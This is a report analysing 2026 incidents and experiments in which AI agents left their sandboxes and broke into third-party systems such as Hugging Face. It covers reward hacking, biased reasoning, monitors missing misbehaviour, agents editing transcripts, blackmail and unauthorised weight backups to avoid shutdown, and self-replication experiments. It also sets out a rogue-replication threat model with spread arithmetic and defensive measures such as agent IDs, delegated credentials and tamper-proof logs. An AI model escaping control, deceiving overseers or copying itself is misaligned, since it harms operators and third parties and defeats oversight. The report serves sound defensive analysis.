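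| AISI's test, July 2026 | Test | Internet opened on purpose; sandbox held | No resulting harm found | AISI's general security monitoring, within about three days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, police tip | Test | None, as the form was public | False tip, marked as spam | Anthropic, which told the police after 81 days |

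## Why do agents exceed their permissions, and would they copy themselves unasked?

In the published incidents, agents usually exceeded their permissions because they kept working on an assigned task after the permitted methods had failed. Flawed training probably made them more willing to do this, and vague instructions made it easier. In experiments, agents have also copied themselves without being told to, but in the best-documented cases they were trying to keep a service running, as the researchers had asked. No public account of the incidents describes an agent copying itself to avoid shutdown.

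An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence of its motives, but it may leave out things that influenced the agent. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) therefore also consider what the agent appeared to believe, which alternatives it had, and whether changing the situation changes its behaviour.

### Narrow pursuit of a task

In three of the four break-ins that Anthropic's September 2026 report examines, the agent got stuck before it broke in. Claude Opus 4.7 had taken about 1,800 actions against its permitted target without finding the answer. An internal research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target. The exception was Claude Mythos 5, which settled on its harmful plan within the first 70 of nearly 1,900 actions.

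The company found what it calls recklessness in these agents, meaning that they kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. It found no sign that any of them had a goal beyond its task.

One experiment supports this explanation particularly well. Researchers replayed the internal model's run with an added instruction that let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up within four turns in every replay that started where it lost its target, but within ten turns in only 40% of replays that started later, when it was already debating whether the internet was real. The early Opus 4.6 agent had tried to abort eight times during the real incident, though the command did not work, and an agent that wanted to break into companies for its own sake would have had no reason to quit.

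The Hugging Face attack fits this explanation less well. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents. It labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, but 66 as also having a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the others, which an agent interested only in its own score would not do. One that still had a large budget left concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Their training in teamwork may have led the agents to treat requests on the message board as part of the job.

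### Did the agents think the setting was simulated?

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It had told its agents that they were offline, so it said they might have mistaken real companies for part of the exercise. In September it withdrew the claim, admitting that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now thinks that biased reasoning played a large part, meaning that the models interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on.

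To test this, researchers took each result Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed it to a separate session of the same model, without the context. These sessions judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified only about 1% as real. The gap was smaller for the internal model, with 66% out of context and 31% while it was debating the question.

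The researchers also strengthened the evidence that the systems were real, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The model then acknowledged that they might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time with or without the stronger evidence. An explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped the original plan, though in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out instead.

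An honest mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because a model that had only misread its surroundings should have changed course when it got better evidence. But these results do not establish that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and found only weak hints of hidden doubt when it tried to read the model's internal state. The model's answers did depend on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise.

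The monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the biased reasoning and about 50% when researchers removed that reasoning.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as real but wrongly inferred that it had permission to attack, because it could reach the company from the exercise and the name matched. When researchers paused the run to ask, it called the company real in 89% of answers and claimed authorisation in 75%. More evidence that the company was real barely changed its behaviour. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which it interacted with the company's site from 69% to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero.

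### Unclear instructions

Better instructions might therefore have prevented some of the harm. Anthropic's prompts had not stated which systems were off limits. The company now asks outside testers to phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the agent that it has no access. An order still applies if someone has connected the machine to the internet by mistake. Testers should also check that each task is solvable.

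OpenAI's instructions were much clearer. According to Wijk and colleagues, the company told each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach. The agents discussed this restriction at length and worked very hard to get around it.

Instructions can also lose their effect during a long run. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's harmful actions with a reminder to interact only with systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The real runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a rule at the start of the prompt may have had little influence by the end.

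### Training that rewarded cheating

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward for good results. If a task is flawed, the model may earn the reward without doing what the designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it forms an idea of what its grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn about their scorer fit that description well.

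To test whether this kind of training could lead to break-ins, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations. The same model without this training did not go as far. Anthropic reported in September that in a simplified recreation of the Hugging Face attack, the model trained in those environments attacked in 38% of runs, while eight of the company's ordinary models never did.

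This is good evidence that reward hacking can cause such behaviour, but it doesn't show how much reward hacking contributed to the real incidents. The experiment concentrated flaws that developers normally try to remove, though they don't always succeed. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems, including reward hacking and broken tasks.

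Anthropic found no single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Mild forms appeared in 3.4% of training episodes early on and 2.0% late in training, so the rewards did not seem to be reinforcing them. The company's choice of which version to release probably contributed. It had trained one version with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and one without them. It released the version without them, which its staff found much more usable, and now considers that a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

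### Do later models behave better?

To compare models, Anthropic simulated parts of the incidents. Another AI system invented the simulated environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour, so these runs did not repeat the original incidents.

In one scenario, an agent could solve a hacking exercise only by going outside the permitted scope. A run counted as severely harmful if the agent did something such as fake an identity, deceive a person or break into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 33% for the later Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Claude Opus 5. A second scenario used ordinary programming work that an agent could not finish without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox.

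| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox during programming work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

If each model had 150 runs, the fall from 82% to 33% is far too large to be chance. But Mythos 5 was an outlier. The four older models scored between 21% and 39%, so Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 only returned to the earlier range. The programming scenario provides better evidence of steady improvement. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate there, although the company's commentary names Mythos 5 as the worst.

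It is also unclear how the later models would behave on real systems. They took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was fake. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 did, and were less likely to cause severe harm when they did. The difference in how often they reached it depends partly on how convincing the simulation was. Anthropic does not know how often the conditions that led to these actions arise in ordinary use. These are the company's own results, and in September it signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents independently.

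### Imitation of stories about AI

Language models learn from text that includes stories in which an AI rebels or escapes. An agent might act out such a story when its situation resembles one. Some messages between the Hugging Face agents read like science fiction. In one, an agent asked another to accept "permadeath" for the sake of an experiment.

Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment is evidence against imitation of stories as the main cause. Claude Opus 4.8 never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a variant of it with the extra training did, and both had presumably learned from the same stories. Stories may still influence what an agent does once it has started to break rules, which the experiment did not test.

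### Self-preservation as a means to other goals

Avoiding shutdown helps an AI agent achieve almost any goal, so an agent could try to preserve itself without fearing death. For example, an agent that runs a company's payroll can't do so after someone shuts it down, but a copy on another machine could continue the work. An agent with a harmless task could therefore copy itself to survive, even if no one trained it to value its own existence.

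The argument is much weaker for an agent whose goal ends once a short task is done. It is also weaker for an agent that wants to do what its operator asks, because resisting shutdown would defeat that goal.

Some experiments support the argument. Lynch and colleagues describe simulated tests from 2025 in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, though Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests. In one of their 2026 simulations, an AI company was about to train a model in a way that might stop it reporting on its own inner states, and the agent running the experiment had already objected. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 did so once, by making an unauthorised backup of the model's saved weights.

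That backup is the closest of these results to unprompted copying of weights, but it comes from a single run of a fictional scenario. The researchers had also searched for situations that would produce such failures, so the rates are a poor guide to how often they happen in everyday use. The results are still evidence that agents sometimes act against their instructions for reasons other than finishing the task.

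Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were willing to risk their own runs for the group, which is evidence against a strong drive to survive. Their habit of passing on notes may help explain this, since an agent has less reason to preserve itself if its work will continue without it.

### Copying to keep a service running

Version 1.5 of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from February 2026, describes an experiment in which nobody explicitly told the agents to copy themselves. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of computers managed together. The researchers told each agent that its main job was to keep the service available and that it had to act if the number of running copies fell. An automatic process then kept shutting copies down.

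An agent could add copies to the existing group, where the process would shut them down again, or set up a separate group that the process did not affect. Both counted as replication, but only setting up a separate group completed the task.

| Model | Started at least one copy | Set up a separate group | Went beyond three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
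| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, with reasoning | 60% | 0% | 0% |
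| Qwen3, 8 billion, without reasoning | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion, with reasoning | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion, without reasoning | 100% | 10% | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 20% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 0% | 30% |

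Of the 21 model variants, 18 started a copy at least once, but only seven ever set up a separate group. Every rate is a multiple of ten, which suggests ten runs per variant, so small differences between models mean little. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably complete the task more often.

In many failed attempts, agents made more copies than a successful attempt needed. Some kept adding copies to the shrinking group. One agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet successfully set up a separate group, then created another when it saw that the old one was still shrinking. Copying can therefore become excessive because an agent misjudges whether it has finished, even if it has no wish to spread.

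The researchers describe the separate groups as an "escape" and a self-preservation strategy, which goes further than their evidence. The agents had been told to keep the service available, and starting copies is a normal way to do that. The copies also stayed in the same cluster, where an administrator could have removed them. Where the agents ran on hosted models such as Claude and GPT-4o, the copies could not have included the model's weights.

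An earlier experiment by the same laboratory is more worrying. Agents had to keep a service running under changing demand, and a threat of shutdown could lead models to plan to replicate even when their instructions prohibited it. Even in that experiment, though, shutdown threatened the assigned job as well as the agent.

### Has any agent copied itself to survive?

An agent that copies itself only as a side effect of a task would be expected to stop once the task is finished or it finds an easier way to do it. If the agent is copying itself to survive, it should continue even after its operator cancels the task, and it might hide the copy. Researchers could test for this by telling an agent that another system will take over its work, then threatening to shut it down. If it still copied itself, the task would not explain why, because the other system would be doing the work.

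Whether an agent copies itself as a side effect or in order to survive affects which remedies are likely to work. A limit on the number of copies and a clear rule for when to stop may be enough for a side effect, but an agent trying to survive would have a reason to get around both. An unwanted copy uses the same resources on the owner's computer in either case.

None of the published accounts of the Hugging Face break-in, or of the incidents that Anthropic and AISI disclosed, describes an agent copying itself to survive. This is only modestly reassuring, because most of those agents had little to gain from a copy. Wijk and colleagues also did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

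## Could copies survive and spread outside a laboratory?

No published account describes AI copies surviving and spreading on their own outside a laboratory. Whether they could depends mostly on how quickly each copy makes another and how quickly people remove copies. Agents have become much better at breaking into computers and setting up copies, which speeds up replication, but hardly anyone has measured how quickly people remove the copies.

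### The rogue replication argument

Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes set out a threat model for METR in November 2024 under the name "rogue replication". As an argument, it has four premises:

1. An agent gets free of its operator, so nobody responsible for it can switch it off.
2. It obtains money and computers.
3. It uses them to run more copies, which do the same, so the population grows.
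4. The population resists removal well enough that people can't shut copies down as fast as new ones appear.

The argument needs all four premises to hold. An agent that escapes but can't pay for a server stops when the bill is due, and one that earns enough to keep running but never spreads stays on a single machine that somebody could find. If each premise had a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the chance of all four holding would be about 6%. But the first premise is trivially met for an openly published model, because a person can start an agent on it and leave it running.

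In August 2025, METR applied the threat model to OpenAI's GPT-5 and concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to make rogue replication possible. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, but warns that the approach will need considerable work as models improve.

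In November 2025, METR repeated the exercise for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long they take a human expert. The new model's time horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to almost six hours. A deliberately aggressive extrapolation gave OpenAI's models a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered even a 20-hour time horizon too short for rogue replication.

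One of its reasons was reliability. The time horizon at an 80% success rate is roughly a quarter as long, and an agent hiding from fraud investigators or the police would need to succeed more often than that. Another was that agents did worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. Some could solve hour-long programming problems but still made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

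METR's forecast was careful but narrow. It covered OpenAI's models for six months and assumed no sudden jump in progress. METR relied on statements from OpenAI that it had not verified, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. The forecast period ended in about May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* examined a related risk in agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between mid-February and mid-March 2026. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an AI-generated summary, the main finding was that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. This supports the first premise but provides little evidence about the other three, since an agent hidden in a developer's data centre uses the developer's computers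 and doesn't have to find its own.

### Which premises have become more convincing?

Later evidence has strengthened the first premise most, because OpenAI's agents left their sandboxes unprompted to break into Hugging Face. The break-in also weakens METR's argument that agents are much less capable in the real world than in tests. However, the models themselves stayed on OpenAI's hardware, so the agents never ran independently of the company.

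The evidence on obtaining computers is also stronger than it was in 2024. Palisade's agents broke into prepared machines and got models running on them, which nobody had shown when METR published its threat model. The experiment did not require the agents to search for suitable machines that somebody else owns and defends.

There is much less evidence that an agent could earn enough to pay for its own server. A replica on a server that costs $50 a day would have to earn $50 a day to keep running, and $100 a day to support a second copy until that copy had its own income. It would have to do this month after month, even when accounts are closed and customers don't pay. None of the main replication experiments required an agent to pay for anything. The ROME agent mined cryptocurrency, but nobody reported it spending any, and Claude Mythos 5 tried and failed to get money.

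An agent running on stolen computing power needs no income, because the victim pays for the hardware and electricity, but the victim also has a reason to look for the intruder. Renting a server is less likely to attract attention, but it creates a customer account and a payment record, and the host may check the customer's identity. Money matters most for an agent that needs expensive hardware for a long time.

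OpenAI's agents quickly got back onto the internet after the company's fixes in early July, which gives the fourth premise some support. But OpenAI had restarted the agents itself, so their return does not count as resisting removal.

### The arithmetic of growth and removal

Let b be the average number of new copies that each existing copy makes per day, and d the fraction of copies that defenders remove per day. If both stay constant, the number of copies after t days is:

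N(t) = N(0) × e^((b − d)t)

The population of copies grows if new copies appear faster than existing ones are removed. To shrink it, defenders need to keep removing copies faster than new ones appear, but they don't need to find every copy at once.

A population that doubles every three days has a net growth rate of about 23% a day (ln 2 ÷ 3 = 0.231), after accounting for the copies defenders are already removing. To stop the growth, defenders would have to remove at least another 23% a day. This is a continuous rate, which assumes removals happen throughout the day. If defenders instead cleared machines once a day, they would need to remove about 21% of the copies they found running each time.

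| Doubling time | Net growth rate per day | Extra share to remove in a daily sweep | Time from one copy to about 1,000 | Time to about a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 69% | 50% | 10 days | 20 days |
| 3 days | 23% | 21% | 30 days | 60 days |
| 7 days | 10% | 9% | 70 days | 140 days |

The last two columns show why early detection matters. With a three-day doubling time, a two-week delay multiplies the number of copies by 25. Hugging Face shut its intruders out about two days after they first ran commands on its servers, and a population would grow by only 59% in that time. Some of the break-ins by Anthropic's agents went unnoticed for up to 16 weeks. Nothing was replicating in either case, but 16 weeks would allow 37 doublings, enough to exhaust any supply of vulnerable machines.

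Defenders can also reduce b. Suppose each copy makes 0.33 new copies a day (b) and defenders remove 10% of copies a day (d), which gives the same 23% net growth. A copy then lasts ten days on average and makes about 3.3 others. Defenders could stop the growth by cutting the average life of a copy to less than three days, or by securing 70% of the machines that copies could use, so that most attempts to spread fail and b falls just below d. They could also combine the two and do less of each.

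While there are only a few copies, they may all die out by chance. If each copy faces the same steady risks, the probability that a single copy and all its descendants die out is d ÷ b, which is 30% in this example. With ten copies already running, the probability that all ten and their descendants die out is about six in a million. Removing the first few copies therefore helps far more than removing the same number later.

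Real populations would soon depart from the formula, because growth slows when few suitable machines remain and removals tend to come in bursts. If every copy gets in through the same flaw, one software update can block most new infections within days. The update would block fewer infections if copies could find other ways in, or if some owners never installed it.

Clearing a population of copies also takes time after it stops growing. If defenders halved it every three days, 1,000 copies would take about a month to fall to one. That last copy could restart the growth if defenders stopped too early.

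### Cheap household devices

The best-known estimates of speed and scale come from Anthropic's October 2026 research on television boxes and other cheap devices. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on such devices to have "a doubling time of days". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that each copy would take a day or more. The three-day figure used above is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's estimate, but they have not observed a population of replicators on these devices.

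There is little doubt that many devices are vulnerable. A conventional botnet (a network of infected machines under one controller) called Kimwolf took over more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android television boxes. A replicator that started on one device and doubled every three days would reach that size in about nine weeks, assuming that nobody slowed it down and that every device could run it.

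Two million infected devices would be a serious problem for their owners but would not make a powerful AI system. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic's researchers estimate that a network the size of Kimwolf would have about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 chips, which would fill five typical eight-chip servers. Divided into groups of 15, as in Anthropic's experiment, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, but every copy would be very slow.

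Smaller models fit on one device but are less dependable. Saxton put a model with one billion parameters on the small computer that runs his lights, and gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It obeyed the rules at first, then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One informal trial is weak evidence, but a replicator would have to do much harder tasks than controlling lights, and do them on unfamiliar machines.

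A model's ability to adapt to unfamiliar devices would be an advantage over ordinary malware, but the model would be at a large disadvantage on devices that ordinary malware can already infect. Kimwolf did not need to copy gigabytes of weights to each new device or wait a day for each copy. A criminal who only wants to infect many television boxes has little reason to put a language model on each one.

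The main worry is therefore persistence. Zhou and Freeman point out that there would be no central place to switch such a population off. An ordinary botnet usually receives orders from servers, which the police can sometimes seize. A replicator that carries its own model can decide what to do next without contacting anyone. The owner of an infected device may not notice either, since few people monitor what devices like their television box are doing.

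Anthropic's researchers also describe some advantages for defenders. A spreading model would send large files between devices that don't normally communicate, which internet providers could detect. Providers could then quarantine infected customers, which would raise d without anyone visiting each home. This proposal is sensible because it relies on the transfer of weights, which a replicator can't easily do without. If copies fetched their weights from a public download site instead, the site could look for unusual requests and refuse them.

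The share of infected homes that providers quarantine would matter as much as how quickly they act. Suppose providers serving 80% of infected homes quarantined all of those homes within a day. Copies in the other 20% could still double every three days, which would return the population to its former size in about a week. Quarantine also cuts off people who have done nothing wrong, so providers would need a quick way to restore service after a false alarm.

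### Openly published and closed models

Openly published models are an easier starting point for a rogue population than closed ones. Nobody has to steal the weights, and the developer can't recall them or see where they are running. Small open models also run on hardware that is common and poorly secured.

At the other extreme, Nolan reports that some of the largest closed models are thought to have more than five trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up five terabytes and fill the memory of more than 60 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A copy would first have to get out of the developer's systems, then find a data centre with that much spare capacity and keep using it unnoticed. Only a limited number of companies own such hardware, so investigators would know where to look.

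Much of the scepticism among security experts comes from these requirements. One of them, Watkins, told Live Science that copying a full language model "is not like copying a small worm across a network". He thinks it is infeasible at present for something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself, because of the resources it would need. Experts also expect that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would produce a lot of suspicious traffic. Watkins is more immediately concerned about people using AI in their attacks.

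Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, is much more worried. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes him as saying that before long "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", because it could copy its weights to thousands of computers around the world. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, replied that the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases" and that even moderate monitoring could make the results look far less frightening.

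Ladish and Watkins may be thinking of different models. Thousands of copies of a five-trillion-parameter model would need hundreds of thousands of high-end chips, so Watkins is right about models of that size for now. A 27-billion-parameter model like the one that copied itself in Palisade's tests could spread to thousands of computers with far less hardware. Its size would not rule out Ladish's scenario, but it is less capable. O'Reilly's objection applies to both models, since Palisade's agents never faced a security team.

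The protection that comes from a model's size will also be temporary if small open models keep catching up with larger ones, as Zhou and Freeman project. Abilities that now require a data centre would then run on cheaper machines. Guarding closed weights would still be worthwhile, because it would give defenders time to fix the easiest targets.

Withholding open models would also hinder defenders. Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2, the model behind Anthropic's test worm, to analyse the July attack.

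### Why reviewers called the evidence "speculative"

Uuk and colleagues published a review in October 2026 that asks how good the evidence for loss of control is, not how likely the event is. They assessed 19 studies on eight properties of AI systems, including autonomous replication, by three criteria:

- Construct validity is whether a test measures what it claims to measure.
- Content validity is whether it covers the whole of the ability.
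- External validity is whether the results would carry over to the real world.

Three authors separately rated each study on each criterion as reasonable, needing caution or insufficient, and the majority rating was used. A study's evidence counted as speculative if it was rated insufficient on any criterion. If most of its ratings were "needing caution", the evidence counted as weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on the direction of the findings.

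For autonomous replication, the reviewers assessed only the March 2025 study by Pan and colleagues at Fudan University and AISI's RepliBench. They gave both a rating of reasonable for construct validity and caution on the other two criteria. They counted the Fudan study as evidence that models can replicate and RepliBench as evidence that they can't. Under their rules, one weak result in each direction makes autonomous replication "speculative".

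The label therefore comes from a disagreement between two studies of similar quality, and the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Fudan's agents had to copy an open model to a prepared machine. RepliBench also tested whether agents could get weights past security measures and pass an identity check, so a model could do well on Fudan's test and badly on RepliBench without the results contradicting each other. The reviewers acknowledge that the studies are complementary, but their scoring system cannot reflect this.

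The rating also depends on the raters' judgement. The reviewers found that a more generous rater would raise autonomous replication to "weakly plausible", while a stricter one would leave it as speculative. One of the three raters found the content validity of both studies insufficient. Across all the properties, all three raters agreed on 60% of their 75 scores.

More importantly, the review is out of date on this subject. The reviewers stopped looking for studies in August 2025 and covered only systems available by the middle of that year, so the review does not include Palisade's break-ins, Anthropic's device tests or the events at Hugging Face. If Palisade's study received the same scores as Fudan's, the count would be two to one in favour of replication, which might change the rating to "weakly plausible". The rating would not go any higher, because Palisade's targets were as artificial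 as Fudan's in most respects.

Uuk and colleagues doubt that research can ever close that gap completely, writing that high external validity "may be structurally unachievable" for the most dangerous properties. The most realistic test of whether replicas could survive outside a laboratory would be to release some, which no responsible researcher would do. The absence of evidence from realistic tests therefore doesn't show that AI agents lack the capability.

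Researchers could still safely measure more of the fourth premise by running copies on an isolated network, with realistic defences and a working security team, and timing how long they last before somebody removes them. Repeating the test with slower responses, or with some machines left unmonitored, would give a range for d. The published experiments give some idea of how well agents can make copies, but no figure for how quickly defenders can remove them.

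## Which technical measures would tie an agent to a responsible operator?

Identifiers, delegated credentials and protected activity records could together show who started an agent and what it was allowed to do. They work best when the operator cooperates and the agent uses its own identity. An agent using a stolen password appears in the records under someone else's name, and a copy on a stranger's computer may leave no trace of its operator. Most of these measures are still proposals or drafts, so the best way to judge them is by what they would have changed in known incidents.

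### Agent identifiers

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each "instance", roughly one chat session or one agent working for one user. The ID combines a unique string with information such as the system's past incidents and the IDs of any agents that started it or that it started. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes a similar identifier that would link an action to the agent's user, its developer and the company that runs it.

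A fingerprint of the model's weights can't tie an agent to a responsible operator. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that agents running on identical weights share the same fingerprint, so the fingerprint can't distinguish a replica from the original.

The website or other service that the agent contacts would check the ID. Somebody could cheat by altering an ID on its way to the service, forging one in another company's name, or attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Existing encryption and digital signatures protect against the first two. Preventing the third requires binding the ID to what the agent sends.

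Identifiers would have helped most with the false tip to the Philadelphia police. If the form had asked for an ID and the agent had supplied one, the police could have contacted Anthropic that day instead of hearing about it 81 days later. Identifiers would have made much less difference at Hugging Face, because an agent that is breaking in has no reason to identify itself.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace agents that carry no ID. Someone puts a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, into content the agent reads, and the company that provides the agent searches its records for that text. The paper reports near-perfect detection with simple canaries when nobody is trying to evade them. A version designed for hostile settings survives paraphrasing. Hugging Face spent a week not knowing whose agents had attacked it. A method like this might have identified them as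 OpenAI's within that week, provided that OpenAI's search covered internal tests as well as customers. But the method needs a provider with records to search, so it wouldn't trace an open model that someone runs at home.

Identifiers also depend on users' cooperation. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service, modelled on the one Let's Encrypt runs to issue security certificates to websites, for people who run their own agents, but it would help only those willing to use it. A user could also hide the link between two agents by copying the first one's inputs into the second by hand.

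A service could also give agents a separate way to connect, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls an agent channel. If a worm based on a language model were spreading, the service could close this channel and keep the human one open. This would only work if most agents used the agent channel, so the paper suggests making it faster and more convenient for them than the human one.

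### Delegated credentials

If an agent logs in with its user's password, the service can't tell the agent from the user. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate credential that lets a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent acting for a particular person, and that this person has authorised the action. The credential contains the agent's identity, its permissions and their limits, and a signature linked to the user's digital identity.

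One example is an agent that buys a flight. The user could give it her credit card number and tell it to stay within a budget, but then the budget holds only if the agent follows the instruction. With a delegated credential, the booking service stores the card and enforces the spending limit itself. This matters because an instruction can lose much of its effect within a few turns, as Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident showed.

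South and colleagues build on OAuth 2.0, a standard that many websites already use to let one program access a user's account on another service. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth 2.0 needs changes because it assumes that a person is there to give consent and that permission passes only once, from one program to one service. Without changes, an agent tends to end up with either its user's token or a permanent key that gives it too much access. There is also no standard format for recording a chain of delegations.

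*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes rules for chains in which agents pass on permissions. No agent could pass on more permission than it has, and services would have to check the whole chain. The proposal also recommends time limits and calls for a reliable way to revoke permission.

These rules would have helped at several points in the Hugging Face case. Many of OpenAI's sandboxes shared one credential for the software service, so the credential alone could not show which agent was using it. The 14 Hugging Face credentials that an agent found in a public dataset might have been useless if they had expired after a day. Short lifetimes would not have been enough on their own, because one of the keys that agents stole let them create new administrator credentials. An agent with such a key can replace credentials that expire. Operators need to keep these keys away from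 agents, and replace them if an agent may have seen them.

Leaving fewer credentials where agents can find them would also help. *AI Identity* describes a vault that stores the real credentials and gives programs only a reference to them. Such a vault would have left fewer credentials for the early versions of Mythos Preview to find.

Delegated credentials don't help against an agent that gets in through a software flaw, and they can't reveal that an agent is using a person's ordinary password.

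### NIST's project

In a concept paper for NIST, Booth and colleagues mostly pose questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware, and how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. They also consider several existing standards, including OAuth.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a 10 November conference session on the next steps. The planned result is a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products.

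The project covers agents inside an organisation and, for now, leaves out "external agents from untrusted sources". That is a sensible place to start, because a company controls its own systems, but this scope excludes a replica that arrives from somebody else's network.

### Activity records

Booth and colleagues also ask how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and link each action to the person who authorised it. The agent should not be able to edit its own log, so a separate program can store a copy of each action and its result where the agent has no permission to write. Each entry can include a code calculated from the entry before it, so that changing an old entry produces a mismatch later in the log. Somebody who controlled the whole store could recalculate every code, so the operator should regularly send the latest code to an outside party, who can then check that earlier entries have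 not changed.

A protected log would have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face from editing their transcripts afterwards. It would not have exposed the trick when one of them made a command print the wrong word, because the log would have recorded the word as printed.

When an agent acts on another system, investigators can compare its transcript with that system's records. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack without relying on the agents' account. The monitoring system needs protection too, since OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool.

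Records of approvals need the same care. *Law at the Speed of AI* discusses a system in which staff approve an agent's request for more access through the messaging service Slack. The approval is stored separately from the permission it changed, so if someone edits or deletes the message, the evidence of what was authorised no longer matches what the agent could do.

A record of an agent's actions helps only if someone reviews it. Anthropic had the transcripts of its agents' break-ins long before it noticed the break-ins. The record also covers only the operator's own systems, so it doesn't show what a replica does elsewhere.

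### Security of model weights

Guarding the weights would prevent a closed model from leaving its developer. The research organisation RAND set out five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The lowest should stop amateurs, the middle level should stop criminal gangs and many insiders, and the highest is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The report recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and limiting who can access them.

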